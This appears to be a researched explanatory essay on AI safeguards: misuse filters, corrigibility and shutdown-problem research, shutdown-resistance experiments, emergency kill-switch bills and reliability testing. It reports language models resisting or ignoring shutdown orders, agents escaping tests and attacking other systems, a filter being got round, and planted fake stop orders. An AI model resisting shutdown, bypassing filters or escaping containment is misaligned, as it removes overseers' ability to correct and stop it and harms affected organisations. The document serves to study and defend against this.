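These results are harder to get around than the undecidability objection to machine-checked proofs. A verifier can reject every program that lacks a proof and still accept many useful programs. But in the cases these results cover, harmful requests look exactly like harmless ones, so a filter can't reject the harmful requests without also rejecting the harmless ones.

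But the main theorem shows only that some models cannot be filtered, and Claude and GPT-6 may not be among them. Ball and colleagues accept that their model is contrived, but reply that weaknesses that seemed artificial have led to real attacks before, such as the 2016 theft of over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network. The theorem also doesn't apply to Anthropic's newest filter, which falls outside the third assumption because its probe reads the model's internal activity. This doesn't guarantee that the probe catches everything.

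### Raising the cost of misuse

Companies reply that a filter does not have to be perfect. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* accepts that perfect resistance is probably impossible at present. The company aims to make sure that any way past the filter either works only for a few narrow tasks or takes a lot of resources to find. It also monitors use so that it can stop attacks that succeed.

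The argument is strongest for projects with many steps. Based on their most successful tester's results, Sharma and colleagues assumed that an attacker has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a weapon required ten such answers and the chances were independent, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 percent. A novice could not easily tell which answers were wrong or incomplete. An expert could fill some gaps from other sources, so the filter would be less of an obstacle. It also offers less protection against harms that need only one good answer.

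In June 2026, there was a dispute over how much a partial filter failure matters. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to do some security work that its filter should have blocked. The US government responded with restrictions that led Anthropic to withdraw the model for over two weeks. Anthropic found that several weaker models could produce the same results. It retrained the filter, which now blocks that technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless programming.

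Anthropic then proposed, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, to grade such failures by four criteria: how much ability the attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many tasks the technique works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can obtain it. Easy sharing weakens the argument that filters help by making attacks take more effort. One skilled person may need weeks to find a technique, but once it is public, anyone can use it with almost no effort. A company that runs the model itself can then retrain its filter, but the publisher of an open-weight model cannot change the copies people have already downloaded.

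## Building a system that does not resist being switched off

When every other lock fails, people can still limit the harm by switching the system off. For most machines, such as a kettle, this depends only on the wiring, because the machine cannot interfere with its switch. An AI agent that plans ahead and acts through other software may be able to influence whether anyone switches it off. Whether its off switch works therefore also depends on its preferences, meaning here the pattern in the outcomes it chooses.

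### Why a system might keep running

A machine with no fear of death may still have a reason to resist being switched off. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Suppose a robot scores 1 point for delivering coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a 20 percent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it leaves the switch alone, it scores 0.8 on average. If it prevents the shutdown, it scores 1, so a robot that maximises its score will do that, although nobody programmed it to preserve itself. The same reasoning applies to many other goals, a pattern researchers call instrumental convergence.

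In 2023 Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar turned this concern into a counting argument, which Thorstad (2026) examines in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Suppose a system in an unfamiliar situation can shut down or stay indefinitely in one of two other states, and its training has not settled how it ranks the three. If every ranking is equally likely, shutting down comes first a third of the time, and with 99 other states it comes first one time in a hundred.

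Thorstad rejects the assumption that every ranking is equally likely, because training carries over to similar situations. A system trained not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. A system may also have several goals, and one of them, such as respecting people's wishes, could outweigh the advantage of staying on. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds that a result about most possible sets of values reveals little about how a particular system will behave.

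These objections show that resistance is not inevitable. They do not show that ordinary training reliably prevents it, so researchers have tried to design systems that accept correction. Such a system is called corrigible. In 2015 Nate Soares and colleagues set four conditions for it:

- It tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
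- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down as it changes.

### Utility indifference

One early idea, from Stuart Armstrong, was to design a system so that it loses nothing by being shut down. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) describes this as adding a correcting term to the system's utility function, the formula that scores outcomes. The term varies so that shutting down always has the same expected score as carrying on.

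Suppose a system's expected score is 100 points if it keeps working and 0 if someone switches it off. The correction adds 100 points for a shutdown, so the system gains nothing by preventing one. If the correction added 110 points instead, the system would score highest by getting people to switch it off.

Even with a perfect correction, the system leaves a broken button unrepaired if fixing it means losing 1 point of work, because it scores 100 without the repair and 99 with it. It meets the first of the four conditions but not the third. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that Soares and colleagues studied this approach and found that at best it makes a system indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

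*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) proposes a safety layer that gives the system an incentive to protect the layer's key parts. Holtman proved that the layer works in a large set of simulated worlds, provided they contain no hostile forces strong enough to break the safety features.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for a design in which the system has a positive reason to leave the switch working. In their game, a robot is considering an action whose value to a person it does not know. The robot's only goal is to do what is best for that person. It has three options:

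1. It can act at once, without giving the person a chance to stop it.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. The person then allows it or switches the robot off.

Suppose the robot estimates that the action is worth +10 with a probability of 0.6 and −20 with a probability of 0.4. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2

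Switching off is worth 0. A person who always judges correctly will allow the good action and stop the bad one, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

If the person errs 10 percent of the time, they allow the good action in only 90 percent of cases and the bad one in 10 percent. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.1 × (−20) = 4.6

Deferring to the person is still the robot's best option. It leaves the switch alone because the person's decision carries information about whether the action is good. If the switch went off at random, as in a lightning strike, waiting would never be better than both acting at once and switching itself off.

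The paper's main theorem covers any estimate the robot might have. Let U be the action's value to the person. If the person always judges correctly, the advantage of deferring over the robot's next best option is the smaller of two amounts:

- the expected gain from good actions, which is the probability that U is above zero times its average value when it is
- the expected loss from bad actions, which is the probability that U is below zero times the average size of the loss

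In the example, the two amounts are 0.6 × 10 = 6 and 0.4 × 20 = 8, so the advantage is 6. Neither amount can be negative, so deferring to such a person is never worse than the alternatives. If the robot considers both a good and a bad result possible, deferring is strictly better.

### When the robot is too sure

Suppose the robot is certain that the action is worth +10. Acting at once is worth 10, while deferring to the person who errs 10 percent of the time is worth 9, because that person will sometimes stop a good action. The robot does better by its own estimate if it bypasses the switch. The table shows how the choice changes with the robot's confidence that the action is worth +10 rather than −20.

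| Robot's confidence | Act | Switch off | Defer to a person who is always right | Defer to a person who errs 10% of the time | Best choice with the second person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −17 | 0 | 1 | −0.9 | Switch off |
| 60% | −2 | 0 | 6 | 4.6 | Defer |
| 90% | 7 | 0 | 9 | 7.9 | Defer |
| 99% | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 8.9 | Act |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | 10 | 9 | Act |

With the fallible person, the robot defers only if its confidence is between about 18 and 95 percent. Sometimes it should ignore the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not stop just because the child presses a big red button. But the calculation uses the robot's own estimate, which may be wrong. The incentive to defer therefore disappears when the robot is confidently mistaken, which is when people most need an off switch.

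Designers could make the robot less confident in its estimates, but too little confidence also makes it less useful. In simulations, the loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from. The game also assumes that the robot can learn what the person prefers only from the person's decision. A robot with another source of information might do better by bypassing the switch until it had consulted that source.

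The original analysis of human error assumed particular mathematical forms for the robot's beliefs and the person's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended it to any beliefs and any pattern of mistakes, and showed that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Someone would still have to make sure that a real system estimated those statistics correctly.

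### What the person does not know

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows, but a real AI system might have read thousands of files its user has not opened. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) lets each side have information the other lacks. It still assumes that the robot shares the person's goals and that the person reasons perfectly.

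In their example, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The user's operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the user knows which. The code is equally likely to be legacy or modern, and only the assistant knows which. The table gives the value of running the code in each case.

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

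If the assistant always asks first, a user with version 1.0 should refuse, because running unknown code is worth −1 on average. A user with version 2.0 should agree, which is worth 2 on average. Averaged over both versions, always asking is worth 1.

The assistant can do better by running legacy code without asking, which is worth 1 on average, and asking only about modern code. When it asks, users with version 2.0 agree and gain 5, while the others refuse, for an average of 2.5. Averaged over both types of code, this plan is worth 1.75. A perfectly helpful assistant would therefore sometimes act without giving the user a chance to stop it.

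If the user knows nothing relevant that the assistant doesn't, the assistant has no incentive to defer, because asking can't improve the decision. The assistant can always defer without loss when the user knows everything relevant that it knows.

Giving people more information can backfire by making the assistant ask less often. In another version of the example, there are three operating systems, and the assistant always asks when the user can see only the first digit of the version number. When the user can see the whole number, the assistant does best to ask about one type of code and run the other without asking. The user can then infer from the question which type the assistant has and, knowing the exact version, decide correctly. If the assistant asked about both types, the user would have to refuse some harmless code in case it was the dangerous type.

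An assistant that can tell the user everything it has observed can always defer to the user without loss. Garber and colleagues show that limited communication may not be enough, because letting the assistant send a few more messages can make it defer less. Having a system send a short summary before each request for approval therefore does not guarantee that it will keep asking.

### Ranking deference above the task

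In all these games, the robot defers only when doing so has the highest expected value. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes deference a separate objective that comes before the task. The design has five objectives, in this order:

1. Defer to people.
2. Preserve their access to the off switch.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid large side effects.
5. Do the task, for a reward with a fixed upper limit.

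The system adds up its scores on the five objectives, with weights so far apart that a lower objective can never outweigh a higher one. Suppose the task can earn at most 100 points and the smallest failure to defer loses 1,000. Success at the task could then never make up for bypassing a person. If task points had no upper limit, a sufficiently valuable task could outweigh that penalty.

The second objective gives the system a reason to keep the switch working, which utility indifference does not. Nayebi proves that the design is corrigible in a single round of the game with unequal information. Another theorem, which covers many rounds and agents that create other agents, puts an upper bound on the probability of a safety violation even if the system makes small errors in learning each objective and in planning.

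The ranking has drawbacks. In the file example, a system that always deferred would get 1 instead of 1.75, and it would obey a person who was wrong. But people would no longer depend on the system's confidence being justified, which is the purpose of a lock. They would depend instead on how accurately it had learned the five objectives, and the theorem takes the size of any error in that learning as given.

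The guarantee also does not cover a system that an attacker has altered. Nayebi proves that no program can determine, for every altered agent, whether it will ever stop being corrigible. A program can efficiently check whether an agent will stay corrigible for a limited number of future steps, with a small chance of error.

### Interruptions during training

A system can also learn to avoid interruptions by trial and error, without reasoning about off switches. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a warehouse robot. It gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. Going outside therefore earns only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay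 indoors.

In a simplified version of the example, going outside is worth 0.5 on average (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0), while staying in is worth 0.6, so the robot learns to stay indoors even on dry days. The designers gave it the right rewards, but it learned from being interrupted to avoid the place where that happens.

A system is safely interruptible if interruptions do not distort what it eventually learns. It should end up behaving as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. To achieve this, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, and not as an event in the world that it should learn from. Whether this works depends on the learning method, as two common ones show:

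- **Q-learning** values a move by the best action available afterwards. Once the robot is outside, that action is to carry in a box, so going out keeps a value of 1 even if a person then forces the robot to stop.
- **Sarsa** values a move by the action that actually follows. Half the time that action is a forced shutdown, so the value of going out falls to 0.5.

Q-learning is therefore already safely interruptible. Sarsa becomes so with a small change, which makes it update its estimate after an interruption with an action the robot would have chosen instead of the one the person forced on it. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker result for an ideal learner that no computer could run, which suggests that greater intelligence does not by itself rule out safe interruptibility.

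The proofs require the button to fail sometimes during learning and become more reliable over time, because if people always interrupted the robot in the same situations, it might never explore enough to learn the best behaviour. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, a press works about 86 percent of the time after 1,000 steps and 93 percent after a million. Designers can choose a more reliable schedule, but the robot then learns more slowly. An emergency switch that has to work every time would need to be separate from this button.

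The method prevents a system from learning to avoid the button, but it does not stop a system that can work out in advance what the button does from avoiding it. Orseau and Armstrong also leave open whether every learning method can have this property. Scheduled shutdowns may need a different solution, because a robot that stops at 2 a.m. every night should prepare, for example by not starting a delivery at 1:59.

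### No preference about how long to run

In 2024, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved that, under six assumptions about rational choice, a system that prefers the outcome of staying on will reliably try to prevent a shutdown, and one that prefers the outcome of stopping will try to cause one. To avoid both results, Thornley proposes training systems to have no preference about when they shut down.

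Thornley proposes that the system should have preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, a condition called POST, for "preferences only between same-length trajectories". A trajectory is everything that happens up to the moment of shutdown.

Having no preference is different from utility indifference. Suppose a system can collect 2 coins in a short run or 4 in a long one, and is indifferent between them. If the long run now offers 5 coins, the system will choose it, because 5 coins are better than 4, and 4 in the long run were as good as 2 in the short one. A POST system also prefers 5 coins to 4 in a long run, but it has no preference between the short run and either long one. It picks a length at random and then collects as many coins as it can in that time.

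In practice, a system can only change its chances of running for longer. Thornley argues that a POST system would behave as if it could not affect those chances. With some further conditions, it compares two plans that could lead to the same set of run lengths by adding up each plan's value for every length, ignoring how likely each length is.

Suppose people may stop a system early or late, and the system has two possible plans. One leaves the off switch alone, and the other spends some effort on making an early stop less likely.

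| | Value if stopped early | Value if stopped late | Chance of a late stop | Expected value | Sum without probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 10 | 100 | 50% | 55 | 110 |
| Interfere with the switch | 9 | 99 | 99% | 98.1 | 108 |

An ordinary maximiser interferes with the switch because doing so raises its expected value from 55 to 98.1. Thornley's system adds the values of the short and long runs without considering how likely each one is. The effort of interfering slightly lowers both values, reducing the total from 110 to 108, so the system leaves the switch alone.

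### Training for no preference

The training method makes it costly for a system to keep choosing the same length. The system repeats a task many times without being able to remember its earlier choices. Each time it collects coins worth c, it earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how many times the system has already chosen this length, i is the number of the current attempt, k is how many lengths are available, and m is the most it could collect at this length. Dividing by m means that collecting every coin earns as much in a short run as in a long one.

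Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the system chose the long run in its first four attempts. If it collects every coin in the fifth, it earns a reward of 0.9², or 0.81, for another long run and 0.9⁻², or about 1.23, for a short one. It can't alternate between the lengths because it has no memory of its earlier attempts. Its best policy is to choose between them at random with equal probability, and then do the task as well as possible.

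Thornley and colleagues, in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2025), first tried this on simple agents that collected coins on a small grid. Cullen and colleagues used neural networks and tested them on grids not seen in training. A button on each grid delayed the shutdown. The researchers also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of similar choices.

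In the table, usefulness is the share of the available coins that a system collected, given how long it ran. Neutrality is 0 for a system that always picks the same length and 1 for one that picks two lengths equally often. PPO and A2C are standard training algorithms.

| System | Usefulness, ordinary training | Usefulness, new method | Neutrality, ordinary training | Neutrality, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
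| Grid agent (PPO) | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Grid agent (A2C) | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| Language model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

The grid agents became more useful as well as more neutral. Cullen and colleagues suggest that acting randomly kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

The researchers also gave the language model 100 choices in which it could score more by influencing the person overseeing it. It did so 91 percent of the time with ordinary training and 47 percent with the new method. *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a June 2026 post about the project, reports a test in which influencing the shutdown carried a penalty. The average probability of doing so fell from 62 to 30 percent for a Qwen model and from 42 to 23 percent for a Llama model. A system that behaved as the theory predicts would never accept that penalty, so the training has helped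 but is still far from a reliable lock.

Thorstad objects that the method gives up too much performance. The usefulness score compares a system only with others that run for the same length of time, so a system that collects 2 coins out of 2 in a short run gets the top score even if a longer run offered 1,000. The system will choose the short run half the time. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. Thornley replies that in an uncertain world, such a system would work much like an ordinary one that was sure it could not affect when it stopped. Nobody has yet tested this on a realistic task.

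Thorstad also questions whether the problem is as hard as Thornley's 2024 theorem suggests. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting but drop it when its owner asks. Likewise, a system that prefers to keep running may still stop on request, because the request is evidence that continuing would do harm or because the system gives weight to people's wishes. The off-switch game uses the same idea and has the same weakness, because both depend on the system having roughly the right goals. Thornley's condition is meant as a backstop for systems that don't. It is still an open question whether the condition is easier to train reliably than good goals, but Thornley expects that it is, because the length of a run is easy to observe and reward.

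### Self-preservation or confused instructions

In tests from 2025 and 2026, some language models did not reliably obey instructions to shut down or to allow a shutdown (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, 2026; Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, *ShutdownMod*, 2026). Researchers disagree about why.

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, attributes the resistance to shutdown in Schlatter and colleagues' test to ambiguous instructions. The instructions gave the models a task to finish and warned that they would be shut down, but did not make clear which took priority. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda made this clear, the three models they tested always complied. They do not claim that their wording would work everywhere, and they accept that resistance could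 return in a modified test.

According to ScienceAlert, Schlatter's team at the nonprofit Palisade Research suspects that the models had a drive to complete the assigned task, which persisted even when they were explicitly told to allow the shutdown. The team does not claim to have found a will to survive either. Thorstad considers the results weak evidence of a general danger, because the test involved a single harmless task and most of the resistance that remained after stricter instructions came from one model, Grok 4.

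The later experiment by Biyani and colleagues supports part of each explanation. They gave seven models a way to check whether a shutdown order really came from the operator. On one set of programming tasks, this cut Claude Fable 5's rate of disobedience from 23 percent to zero and Qwen 3.8 27B's from 47.5 to 11.7 percent. Much of the disobedience therefore seems to have come from uncertainty about the order. But some models confirmed that an order was genuine and still carried on, often saying they had work to finish. In replays of real programmers' sessions, models disobeyed only 1.4 percent of orders, but about 61 percent of those failures came after such a check. A model's stated reason may not be the real cause, but doubt about who sent the order cannot easily explain these cases.

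A drive to finish its task is enough to make a system resist being switched off, even if it has no drive to preserve itself. The coffee robot resists only because it cannot deliver the coffee once it is off. Clearer instructions help when two instructions conflict, but they may not help when an instruction conflicts with a goal the system acquired in training, a case these experiments did not test.

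The results also show why an off switch should include a way to verify who is using it. Biyani and colleagues found that, without one, fake shutdown orders in files the models were reading stopped Gemini 3.1 Pro in 26 of 32 trials. They never stopped Qwen, but Qwen also ignored nearly half of the genuine orders. Obeying every message that says "stop" lets outsiders easily disrupt a model's work, but a model that often rejects such messages may ignore its own operator. Signed orders let the model distinguish its operator from outsiders, although the operator still needs a way to cut the power or end the program if the model does not comply.

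## Shutting down a deployed model in an emergency

A popular AI model is harder to shut down by cutting the power than a program on one computer, because the model runs on thousands of computers at once. Its weights are files, and the company that owns it keeps copies of them in many data centres, some of which belong to cloud companies. Each user's request goes to whichever copy is free. Switching off one data centre only moves the work to the others, because engineers designed the service to survive that kind of loss.

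### What "off" means

A company can take several steps in an emergency. The times in the table are rough estimates for a company that has prepared for each step.

| Step | Who can do it | How fast | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop one agent | The user, the user's employer or the developer | Seconds | Programs the agent has already started |
| Revoke credentials (the agent's passwords and digital keys) | Whoever runs each account or service the agent uses | Seconds to hours | Data the agent has already copied |
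| Cut off users | The developer, or a cloud company that resells the model | Minutes | The developer's own use of the model |
| Stop every copy on the company's servers | The developer and its cloud companies | Minutes to hours | Copies on other people's machines |
| Halt training | The developer or its cloud company | Minutes | Versions saved during training |
| Return to an older model | The developer | Minutes if it is already running, otherwise hours | Any fault that both models share |

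Stopping the model does not stop everything an agent has started. If the agent has launched a program that copies files every hour, the program will keep running without the model. A critic named Marlin told Computer Weekly that a switch has to reach "what the agent can do and touch, not just its thinking". Revoking credentials does this, but not always immediately, because many services issue a digital pass that stays valid for a fixed time, such as an hour, and do not check it again until it expires.

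The speed of a shutdown also matters more for agents than for chatbots. If 20,000 agents each make six tool calls a minute, a shutdown that takes five minutes lets through up to 600,000 more calls.

A developer can stop a model running on its own servers without deleting it. Keeping the weights and activity records lets investigators find out what went wrong, and lets the developer restart the model if the alarm was false. However, nobody can take back an email that an agent has sent, and the developer cannot switch off weights that it has published or that someone has stolen.

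ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, in which 79 percent had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks had forecast 60 percent. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* reports that an OpenAI agent did not respond to its kill switch, and someone had to stop it by hand.

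### The people who depend on the model

Shutting down a chatbot that writes birthday poems is safe, but shutting down a model that a hospital uses to rank incoming scans by urgency may not be. If that model stops, the scans queue in order of arrival, and a patient with a brain bleed can wait behind someone with a sprained wrist. To shut the model down safely, the hospital needs a working way to sort scans by urgency without it, set up before an emergency.

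The hospital could fall back on an older version of the model, another company's model, simpler software or its own staff. An older version is the quickest to arrange, but it may have the same fault, particularly if both versions were trained on the same data. Another company may not have enough spare capacity. If one developer handles 40 percent of all requests and its rivals handle the rest while running at 80 percent of their capacity, the rivals could take on only another 15 percent of all requests, less than half of what the first developer's customers need. Somebody would have to decide in advance to give hospitals priority over less urgent users, such as advertising agencies.

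Darren Guccione, head of Keeper Security, told ITPro that small firms are the most exposed because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. He advises firms to list where they use AI in critical work, which companies supply it and what it connects to. They can then plan a fallback for each process.

### SB 1047 and the EU AI Act

California's SB 1047 was the best-known early attempt to require an off switch by law. A developer would have needed "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before starting to train one of the largest models, according to the bill's summary on LegiPlex. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI systems were heading.

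Its successor, SB 53, was milder. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, proposed that developers should only have to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control, without having to keep that ability.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The people who oversee such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The requirement gives a hospital a way to stop its own scan-sorting software, but using it does not by itself stop the same underlying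 model for everyone else.

### The AI Kill Switch Act and other bills in Congress

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Within days, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House. It would apply to a company's AI system if training the system used computing power worth more than $100 million, the company offers it to outsiders, and the company and its affiliates together earn at least $500 million a year from it.

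These companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down entirely. The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures such as slowing the model or moving the work that depends on it to a backup.

After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the secretary could order a company to act once one of these has occurred outside structured testing:

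- Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
- The system conceals its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The order must be proportionate. The company has to preserve the weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has complied, and officials then verify its compliance. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force during the review. If the secretary doesn't respond within five days, the request counts as refused. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

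The bill does not mention halting a training run. It excludes incidents during structured testing, so lawyers could argue over whether it covers an incident like the one at Hugging Face, which began in a test and ended outside it. It would probably not cover a company that publishes weights but runs no service for outsiders. Of the five parts of a lock, the bill has a trigger, the power to intervene and a choice of safe states, but it has hardly any rule about release and does not specify when an order ends.

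Ted Lieu called for Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act in 2026 (*Ted Lieu's office's ‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Digital Policy Alert's *AI Kill Switch Act including Artificial Intelligence authority governance* lists the bill as under deliberation.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September to deal with the organisations that agents work in. Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would write standards for finding every agent on a network, verifying who built and runs it, and revoking its access at any time (Gottheimer's office, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*, 2026). Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply these safeguards when buying and using agents. Revoking access would fill part of the gap that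 stopping the model leaves, because a network's owner can cut off an agent whoever made the model.

Two other bills share the name AI Emergency Button Act. On 16 September the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track one, and on 24 September the Republican Tom Kean Jr introduced the other in the House, ITPro reports. On 19 November three members of the House released an outline of a SAFE AI Act, which would include emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* notes that the outline is not yet law.

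### California's plan for emergency orders

Newsom changed course on 18 September 2026, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from tests and attacked other organisations' systems. He gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend, among other things, how the law could require a kill switch (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). He presented the resulting 85-page report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in Washington on 18 November.

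Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* describes a California proposal that would require companies to draw up shutdown plans with their cloud providers for halting training, disabling agents and restricting access. Independent specialists would test these plans regularly and check that a model could not resist a shutdown or copy parts of itself to other servers. Developers would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of the present 15 days, and within 24 hours if a catastrophe was imminent.

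The company would be the first responsible for containing a problem. CalMatters reports that the state's power would apply when a company refuses to act. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. Their order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it, and the state would have to lift it once the danger passed. The state's emergency office would then investigate and update its guidance.

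None of this is binding. Legislators can propose new bills when they return on 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

### The case for emergency powers and the objections

A developer that shuts down its own model loses revenue and may lose customers to rivals, while much of the harm from leaving it on falls on people outside the company. This is the main reason to let someone outside the company order a shutdown. Requiring developers to maintain a working off switch is useful even if no official ever orders a shutdown, because a company cannot build the switch in the middle of an emergency.

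Critics object that the switch will miss many models. Marlin points out that criminals can run open or foreign copies that no US order can reach, and California's report concedes that models already on independent servers are hard to disable. The reply is that the incidents behind these proposals involved models that companies ran themselves. An order could reach company-run models, which include many of the most capable. But the gap in coverage will matter more as published models catch up in capability.

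Marlin also argues that detection is the main bottleneck, since the power to shut down a model adds little during the hours before anyone notices a problem. Faster incident reports and lists of agents would help.

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says that companies might meet the government's minimum and stop there, which would create "a sort of false baseline of safety". Guccione thinks an emergency minimum would be an improvement, because customers could check a control for themselves instead of relying on a developer's assurances. Both could be right, since a working switch can limit an accident without showing that an accident is unlikely.

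A government could also misuse the power. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* observes that the Trump administration would decide when to use it. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company might wait a week for the secretary's answer to its objection. Under a draft bill from Anthropic, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model's release, and only a federal judge could grant the request. That protects better against abuse, but an outside evaluator would have up to 72 hours just to report the danger, which is far too slow when agents are already attacking something. California's plan, in which the order takes effect at once and the developer can go straight to court, seems better suited to an emergency.

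An outsider might try to fake a shutdown order or hold the switch for ransom. The Kill Switch Act would not create a central button, which helps guard against this. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that Homeland Security would have no direct access to developers' servers, so a company's staff could confirm that an order was genuine before carrying it out.

False alarms are harder to avoid, and they are the best argument for milder measures. Suppose shutting a model down for a day costs users $50 million and prevents $1 billion of damage if the danger is real. If the only alternative is to do nothing, officials should shut it down when the probability of real danger is above 5 percent. But suppose they could also slow the model down, which costs $5 million and prevents half the damage. Slowing it is then worthwhile above 1 percent, and a full shutdown is better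 only above 9 percent. At 6 percent, slowing the model gains $25 million on average, while shutting it down gains $10 million.

Officials will rarely know the probability that well. Bureau of AI objects that phrases such as "serious and immediate danger" require judgment rather than measurement, so whoever holds the power will have to interpret them under pressure. The Kill Switch Act's thresholds of 10 deaths or $100 million are easier to apply, but they are met only after the harm has happened.

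The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 shows how an overly broad response can cut off users unnecessarily. The gap was only in the model's cybersecurity filter, so disabling its security work might have been enough, and people could have kept using it for everything else.

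## Showing that a lock holds

A lock may go for months without anything to stop, so people cannot tell from daily use whether it works and need other evidence before they depend on it. Tests provide some, but tests alone are not enough for rare and serious failures.

### What failure-free tests show

If a lock passes n independent tests in a row, people can be 95 percent confident that it fails less than about 3/n of the time. A lock that fails with probability p each time someone needs it has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing all n tests. This chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

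If a lock passes 3,000 tests without a failure, the results support a failure rate below 0.1 percent. With one failure, they support only a rate below about 0.16 percent. Each test also has to be a case in which the lock should act, because letting 3,000 harmless payments through a payment gate is not evidence that the gate would stop a harmful one.

Aircraft must meet a far stricter standard. Regulators require any failure that would prevent a safe landing to be so unlikely that nobody expects one in the working life of all aircraft of that type. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts this at about one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this by tests alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying day and night.

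The rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations in which the lock will be used, and that those situations stay the same. A gate tested with one version of an agent may have to catch different errors after the developers update the agent.

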